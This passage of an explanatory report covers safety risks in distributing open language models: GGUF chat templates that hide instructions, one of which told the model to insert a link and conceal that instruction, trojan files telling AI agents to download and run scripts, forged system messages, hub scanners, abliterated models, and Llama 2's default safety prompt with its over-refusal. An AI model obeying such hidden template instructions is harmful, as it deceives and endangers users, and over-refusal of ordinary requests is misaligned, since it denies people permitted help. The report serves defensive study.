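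To connect a build to its original, the converter would also have to provide a signed record of the source files, tool version and settings. A bill of materials, a standard list of a product's components, could hold this record. The G7 countries' cybersecurity working group published minimum contents for AI bills of materials on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. Ariel Fogel and Omer Hofman, two of the template study's researchers, mention a proposal of their own in the abstract of their talk at OWASP (2026), a software security conference. The proposal would make the chat template a separate, signable item in CycloneDX, a common format for these lists. A developer could then sign a template once, and users could verify the copy in any build, even though the quantized weights differ. Templates that converters had corrected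 would still fail the check.

### Sandboxes and hub scanners

Most GGUF templates are written in Jinja2, a template language that can run arbitrary Python code unless the program rendering the template sandboxes it. JFrog, a software security company, says that llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running llama.cpp, has blocked such code since version 0.2.72, and that Ollama isn't affected. Sandboxing stops a template from taking over the user's computer, but the template can still add harmful instructions to a prompt, because templates are designed to add text to prompts.

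Hub scanners have much the same blind spot. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file for malware each time a publisher uploads a change. It also displays results from outside companies, including JFrog and Protect AI, and in October 2025 VirusTotal (2025) announced a partnership to add its analysis. These scanners mostly look for malicious code, especially in pickle files, a Python format that can run code as it loads. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four newly discovered pieces of malware in public models.

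Fogel and Hofman write in their abstract that the template is the one component none of the scanners checks. That is slightly too strong, since Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* describes a warning for templates that could run code outside a sandbox. The scanners do not appear to look for templates that only change what the model reads. So a clean result for a GGUF file means the scanners found no malicious code, but the template may still contain hidden instructions.

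Scanners could look for such instructions. Fogel and colleagues describe warning signs that would have flagged both altered files in their evaluation, but concede that a careful attacker could disguise a template to avoid them. In November 2026, Fogel and Hofman released an open-source scanner that combines similar rules with a classifier trained on templates from across the hub.

Quantization-triggered behaviour needs a different kind of check, because someone has to run the quantized model to see it. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues urged hubs to do this and said that platforms like Hugging Face did no such testing. If a short test took five minutes per file, testing Hugging Face's 1.8 million GGUF files would take about 150,000 hours of computing time, so a hub could start with the most-downloaded builds.

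### What scans of Hugging Face found

Three large scans have looked for dangerous templates in public GGUF files. The first, Hugging Face's *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024), covered more than 116,000 models and searched for templates that run code. It found one dangerous file, which a security researcher had uploaded as a demonstration. About 70 others looked suspicious but turned out to be harmless.

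In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson also looked for hidden instructions, scanning about 156,000 models listed in January 2026, and found no malicious templates. When the template in a file differed from the one on the repository's page, the change was usually stylistic or an adjustment for another program. Hodgkinson narrowed the hub's thousands of distinct templates to about 50 for manual inspection, so this review may have missed some unusual variants.

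By contrast, *Canary*, a 2026 audit of 185,000 models, flagged 24 templates as malicious. Twenty contained code that could run in a program without a sandbox, and four changed the model's behaviour without running any code. The clearest of the four inserted a link into the conversation and told the model not to mention the hidden instructions. It was in a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment. The audit claims no false positives, but it describes its findings as prompts for review rather than verdicts and identifies no victims.

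Altered templates have therefore appeared on the hub, but none of the three scans documents an attack on real users. The scans examined templates without running quantized models, so they could not have found behaviour triggered by quantization.

### How the platforms responded

Fogel's company, Pillar Security, reported the template problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. According to Fogel, Hugging Face replied a week later that this was a matter of how its website displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in future designs. LM Studio received the report on 20 June and answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones. Neither company had committed to a fix when Fogel and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper.

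The paper doesn't mention any report to Ollama or the llama.cpp maintainers, and neither project appears to have responded publicly to the template or quantization findings. llama.cpp replaced its template engine in January 2026, according to PyPI, but the new engine still renders whatever text a template specifies. Ollama replaces some templates that it recognises with its own versions, which could discard an alteration. But it recognised only one of the ten real templates that the ggufdoctor project tested, and it uses the template in the file when it doesn't recognise it.

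## Protections that maintainers switched on by default

Many open-model projects share LM Studio's position that users are responsible for what they download, but some maintainers have switched a protection on for everyone. Users can nearly always turn these protections off, often with a single setting, so the defaults only protect people who leave them on. Some have lasted for years, though Meta withdrew the best-known one within weeks.

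### The safety prompt that came with Llama 2

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, its official code put a safety prompt before any conversation that had no system message. The prompt told the model to be "helpful, respectful and honest", to avoid harmful or illegal content, and to explain what was wrong with a question that made no sense. Developers could turn it off by sending a different system message.

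Much of the effect of such prompts was already in the weights. Lyu and colleagues describe a training stage called context distillation, in which Meta had the model write safe replies with a safety prompt and then trained it on those replies without the prompt. This taught the model to answer as though the prompt were there. Meta still used the prompt in every evaluation in its technical report, so the published safety results apply to the model with the prompt.

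Over-refusal soon became a common complaint. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a commentary written at the release, dismissed Meta's claimed false refusal rate of 0.05% as clearly false. The disagreement may have come from considering different kinds of questions, since a model can answer nearly every ordinary question and still refuse many that mention killing or drugs.

Meta then removed the prompt as a default and kept it as an example for anyone who wanted to experiment. In its notice, which survives in a copy on the Chinese platform OpenI, Meta said that overly broad instructions to be cautious were one cause of false refusals. It still advised developers to run a safety classifier on the model's output.

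The same update switched on another protection. Llama 2's code built prompts by joining strings, so a user could forge a system message by typing the model's own instruction markers. Meta changed its scripts to strip those markers from user text. Honest users rarely type the markers, so the change hardly affected their prompts.

Lyu and colleagues' tests of models before any fine-tuning give an idea of what the prompt did. The figures are percentages:

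| Model | Safety prompt | School maths problems solved | AdvBench requests answered | DirectHarm4 requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 20.3 | 0.2 | 2.75 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama 2's | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | None | 33.6 | 20.2 | 50.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | Llama 2's | 28.1 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

With the prompt, Llama 2 gave 11 fewer harmful answers to the 400 DirectHarm4 requests, but it also lost two-thirds of its correct answers in mathematics. Some of that loss may come from the scoring, because the program that extracted the answers could have missed correct ones in an unexpected format. The prompt doesn't prevent arithmetic as such, since Llama 2 did well with the prompt after fine-tuning on similar problems. On these figures, Meta gave up little safety by withdrawing the prompt.

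The same prompt would have made a much bigger difference in Mistral's model, which answered half of the DirectHarm4 requests without it, because a default prompt matters more when a model refuses fewer harmful requests on its own.

### Mistral's switch and MPT's built-in prompt

Mistral AI wrote a safety prompt but left it off by default. Developers who set the `safe_prompt` option to true got a short system prompt asking the model to assist "with care, respect, and truth" and to avoid harmful content. Mistral said this prompt reduced helpfulness less than Llama 2's did.

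Mistral AI also no longer recommends the option, and *Guardrailing*, the page that describes it, is now deprecated. The current page, *Moderation & Guardrailing*, recommends moderation rules that the developer writes into each request, and also offers a separate classifier. Both are services on Mistral's own platform that the developer has to ask for, so someone who runs the downloaded weights gets neither automatically.

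MosaicML's MPT chat models had a default prompt in the tokenizer, which inserted it whenever a conversation had no system message. This prompt was harder to lose than Llama 2's because it came with the model's files, whereas Llama 2's depended on developers using Meta's code. Lyu and colleagues count it as a safety prompt, but it only describes a conversation with an assistant that gives "helpful and honest answers". It doesn't mention harm, so it probably did little to increase refusals and gave users little reason to remove it.

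Meta's later models moved further away from cautious defaults. Llama 3 had no default system prompt at release. For Llama 4, Meta suggested a prompt meant to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language (reproduced in *Suggested System Prompt*).

### How much safety prompts changed

In late 2023, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues tested Mistral's safety prompt on 15 models, 11 of them open (*SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*). They sent each model 100 clearly dangerous requests, once with the prompt and once without, and three trained annotators labelled all 3,000 replies. The prompt lowered the share of unsafe replies from 25% to 16% overall, and by 12 percentage points in the open models.

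The prompt's effect varied widely between models. Unsafe replies fell from 50% to 15% for Wizard-Mega and from nearly half to 10% for Mistral-7B. Llama 2 gave no unsafe replies with or without the prompt, which again suggests that its safety came mostly from its weights. Dolly, the least safe model without the prompt, got slightly worse with it (from 69% to 73%), though a change of four replies could easily be chance. Vidgen and colleagues did not test harmless requests, so their results don't show whether the prompt made models refuse them, the problem that led Meta to withdraw its prompt.

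Peng and colleagues measured the effect with VISAGE, their average of a model's safety over copies with randomly altered weights. Higher scores are safer:

| Model | Developer's prompt | No prompt | Llama 2's prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | (none) | 81.1 | 90.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 85.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
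| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

Every model that had a prompt scored lower without it. The loss was 53 points for the first Mistral model and under 5 for Llama 2. The Llama 2 loss may be noise, because Peng's team reports two scores for the same Vicuna v1.5, 77.4 in this comparison and 73.3 elsewhere in the paper.

An application's own system prompt can have a similar effect, since it normally replaces the default. When Peng and colleagues used a role-playing prompt instead, the first Mistral model's score fell from 74.1 to 52.7, while Llama 2's rose slightly. They chose that prompt as an attack, so an ordinary one might do less damage.

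The scores with safety prompts may be too high. Peng and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and they noticed that Llama 2's base version sometimes repeated its system prompt, which the search counted as a refusal. A badly damaged copy of any model could do the same. Llama 2's long prompt, which lists forbidden kinds of content, would give such copies a lot of text to repeat.

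### Safety rules inside the template

A more recent experiment put the protection into the chat template, where a malicious distributor might hide an instruction. The template that Fogel and colleagues built removes role markers from the user's text, much as Meta's scripts did, and then labels that text as untrusted before the model reads it. They tried it on seven models, with and without a safety-oriented system prompt, using 100 jailbreaks collected from real users. The table gives the percentage refused:

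| Model | Neither | System prompt | Template | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-8B | 29 | 39 | 29 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46 | 47 | 53 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56 | 73 | 70 | 63 |
| Phi 3.1 Mini | 63 | 71 | 73 | 79 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 72 | 73 | 84 | 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78 | 80 | 84 | 88 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84 | 87 | 93 | 92 |
| Average | 61 | 67 | 69 | 73 |

Fogel and colleagues report an average gain of 12.5% from using both protections, evidently meaning percentage points. With 100 prompts, each figure has a standard error of up to five points, so the results for individual models are uncertain. Llama refused fewer jailbreaks with both protections than with either alone, but it would take a larger test to tell whether the protections really conflict or the result is due to chance.

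Across all models and settings, the models refused harmless prompts only once in 2,800 tries. But those prompts came from SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions about encyclopedia articles, and even a very cautious model would answer most of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the template avoids the problem that ended Llama 2's default. A test with harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether it does.

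Unlike a default system prompt, a template can apply its rules to every conversation, even when the application sends its own system message. A user can still turn it off by specifying another template, and a server that substitutes its own template would turn it off without the user requesting it. The template was a demonstration, and none of the tools used it by default.

### The image filter in diffusers

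A filter outside the model can be a default too. Hugging Face's diffusers library, which runs image-generating models, switched one on for Stable Diffusion in 2022. It examines the finished picture instead of the prompt, in three steps:

1. CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, turns the picture into a vector.
2. The filter computes the cosine similarity between this vector and 17 stored ones, each representing an unwanted concept.
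3. If any similarity exceeds the threshold for its concept, the library returns a black image.

With a threshold of 0.20, for example, the filter blacks out a picture whose similarity to a stored concept is 0.22 and passes one at 0.19. The stored concepts are sexual, so the filter lets violent pictures through. Its makers released the concepts only as vectors, so users could not tell what the filter checked for or why it had blocked a harmless picture.

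Users can turn off the safety filter by passing `safety_checker=None` when loading the model, and diffusers then prints a warning. The filter remains in the original Stable Diffusion pipeline, but the pipeline that diffusers added for Stable Diffusion XL in 2023 doesn't include it. As people moved to newer models, the default covered a shrinking share of use without anyone withdrawing it.

Image tools on Hugging Face now often have no filter. AI Forensics, a European watchdog, found that seven of nine leading image-editing tools there would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Only 3% had any moderation, a figure that must refer to a larger sample. According to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), the testers did not have to get around any protection,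 and some of the resulting images showed minors. The old diffusers filter looks for nudity, so it might have caught many of these images, but the finding doesn't show whether it would have.

### Guard models and who runs them

For text, the equivalent protection is a guard model. Common guard models differ in what they ask of the operator:

- Meta's Llama Guard labels a text as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, names a category from a fixed list.
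- IBM's Granite Guardian checks for a chosen risk, which can also be a reply that the supplied documents don't support.
- OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy written by the operator together with the text, and reasons about whether the text breaks it. The operator can change the rules without retraining.

Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications, calls such checks "shields". A developer registers a shield, connects it to a guard model and attaches it to the application's inputs or outputs. The framework runs no shields unless the developer attaches them.

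vLLM, SGLang, Ollama and LM Studio don't appear to filter content unless someone adds a filter. They can run a guard model as they would any other model, but the operator has to load it and write the code that acts on its label. A person who downloads an open model to a laptop therefore normally relies on the weights and the template alone.

Companies that host models for others can filter content by default. According to Microsoft, the chat interface of its Foundry platform checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm by default. The check works better when text is labelled as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, and messages sent to a hosted chat interface already have these labels. Customers also can't delete the filter from a server that Microsoft runs.

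The makers of local software have practical reasons not to do the same. The main version of Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion weights, the same number as many of the models it would protect, so running it on a laptop could double the memory needed. A server that checks complete replies also can't show them word by word as the model writes them.

False alarms may be the bigger obstacle. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard catches 90% of harmful requests but also blocks 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 90 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 96% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A default with that record would draw the same complaints as Llama 2's prompt.

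Vidgen and colleagues tested five filters against their annotators' labels. Prompting GPT-4 to classify the replies was the most accurate method, at 89%, while Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, reached 72%. About 80% of the replies were safe, so a filter that approved everything would have scored higher than Perspective on the full set. The results date from 2023, and newer guard models are probably better. But accuracy is still a poor guide to whether a filter should be a default, because it depends heavily on the share of harmful texts in the test.

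### Why defaults against malicious code lasted

Maintainers have had much more success with defaults that stop a model file from running code. The threat comes largely from pickle files. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a scan of Hugging Face in which 95% of the files flagged as malicious were PyTorch models and about 20% opened a reverse shell, which can give an attacker remote access to the user's computer. It adds that security researchers may have uploaded many of the flagged files as experiments.

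Three defaults now stand in the way:

| Protection | What happens by default | How a user turns it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| safetensors, a file format | Hugging Face's Transformers library saves weights as plain numbers with a short description, leaving nothing to execute | Save the weights in the old format |
| `weights_only` in PyTorch | The standard loading function accepts only tensors and a short list of simple data types | Set it to false |
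| `trust_remote_code` in Transformers | The library won't run Python code from a model's repository | Set it to true |

These loading defaults protect the same person who would have to switch them off. Hardly anyone wants a model file to open a reverse shell, whereas Llama 2's system prompt kept users from getting answers they wanted. Loading defaults also require less judgement, because a program can check whether a file contains anything except numbers but can't reliably tell whether someone asking about poisons intends harm. When a loading default blocks something harmless, the user gets an error message with the setting to change, but a user who gets an unnecessary refusal may just conclude that the model is bad.

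The maintainers also made the change easy. Safetensors files load faster than pickle files, so people had a reason to switch even if they never thought about security. PyTorch added `weights_only` as an option in 2022, then warned users before making it the default in version 2.6 in 2025.

`trust_remote_code` has been the weakest of the three protections. A model with a new design may not run in Transformers without its own code, so its model card includes instructions to set the option to true. Many users presumably do so without reading the code. People keep the default until it blocks a model they want to use, and Llama 2's users treated its prompt in roughly the same way.

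### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face also treats malicious code differently from missing refusals. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five repositories with harmful GGUF files that Malspark had exposed. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three had hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November 2026. Ollama's library still offered one of the files, which Cornelißen identified by its checksum, on a page that showed 173 downloads.

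At least four of the five had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. An abliterated model is one whose refusal direction someone has removed. The intended victims therefore seem to have been people looking for models that don't refuse requests.

Models that merely lack refusals mostly stay on the hub. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models there had tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). That is about 0.2% of the hub's three million public models. The count misses models with neutral names and doesn't measure how many people use them.

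Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Whether the ban covers an abliterated model depends on how "designed" is read, because removing refusals makes a model answer everything, including requests for malicious code. Hugging Face could act without a new rule, because it reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances. These terms are from the April 2025 version in *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) by ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies that recorded no change between August and October 2026.

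So far, whether Hugging Face removes a model seems to depend more on its label than on what it can do. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that the uploader had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, without "for offensive cyber" in its name, stayed up. Users have to accept conditions before downloading that version, and the uploader claims it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

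Even the label doesn't explain all of Hugging Face's decisions. Stokel-Walker found a third version of GLM-5.3, from someone else. According to its page, it was built for offensive cybersecurity and had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

Rules based on purpose are common elsewhere. GitHub allows security tools that people can use for both defence and attack, and restricts access only in rare cases of widespread abuse. For tools that make synthetic media, it considers how a project is configured and marketed. Such rules avoid restricting legitimate researchers, but an uploader can often comply by rewriting the description without changing the weights.

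A hub can also make a model harder to use without deleting it. Hugging Face lists lower visibility, private status and gated access among its options. In 2022 it disabled the interactive demo and one-click deployment on the page for GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the forum 4chan. It later blocked access completely.

Removing models from one hub may only move them to another. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, its users organised to save them and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* documents the re-uploads. The ban still had some effect, since people who visited only Civitai could no longer find the models.

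### Do defaults matter if anyone can remove them?

Safety defaults arguably only inconvenience honest users, because anyone who holds the weights can change the settings. An attacker can delete a system prompt in seconds. Removing trained refusals takes longer, but a program called Heretic automates it, and thousands of models with their refusals already removed are available for download. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, describes the result as an "answering machine" and says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, is worried about these models but accepts that they help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

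One argument for default protections is that most users never change a default. Some indirect evidence supports this, since most converters seem to leave the developer's chat template unchanged. But there seems to be no published count of how many people switch off a safety prompt or filter, and people who run models at home may be more willing than most users to change settings.

The two sides are often talking about different people. One such person is a criminal who wants code to break into browsers. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and that with its safety training removed it complied with every harmful request in a separate test. A default prompt on that model would delay the criminal by a minute. The decision that matters here is whether to publish the weights at all, and the default prompt has almost no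 bearing on that decision.

A default can change what happens to people who aren't trying to defeat it, even though an attacker could remove it. These people include a small company that puts an open model behind its customer chat and never thinks about refusals, and a teenager who asks that chatbot how many pills are dangerous. Woodward makes a related point about hubs. Criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that is very different from offering the stripped model to everybody.

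For people like these, a default is worth having if it changes the replies and they tolerate it. Llama 2's prompt changed little in the tests, because the model refused nearly everything even without it, and users resented the extra refusals. Mistral's prompt would have changed far more replies, but developers had to know about it and switch it on, and it is unknown how many did.

An overcautious default could make people less safe. Someone tired of false refusals may download an uncensored build, which no longer refuses requests on any subject and, as Malspark found, sometimes contains a trojan. Nobody appears to have measured how often over-refusal leads people to download such builds, though researchers could ask the people who do.

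Researchers also disagree about what hubs should do. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh the risks, and points out that developers lose control of a model once they release it. Andrew Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction made abliteration possible, says he feels torn. He would like a middle ground between complete developer control and almost no restrictions, so that users could customise a model without losing all its safeguards. The policy an operator writes for gpt-oss-safeguard already works a little like this, but only for operators who install it.
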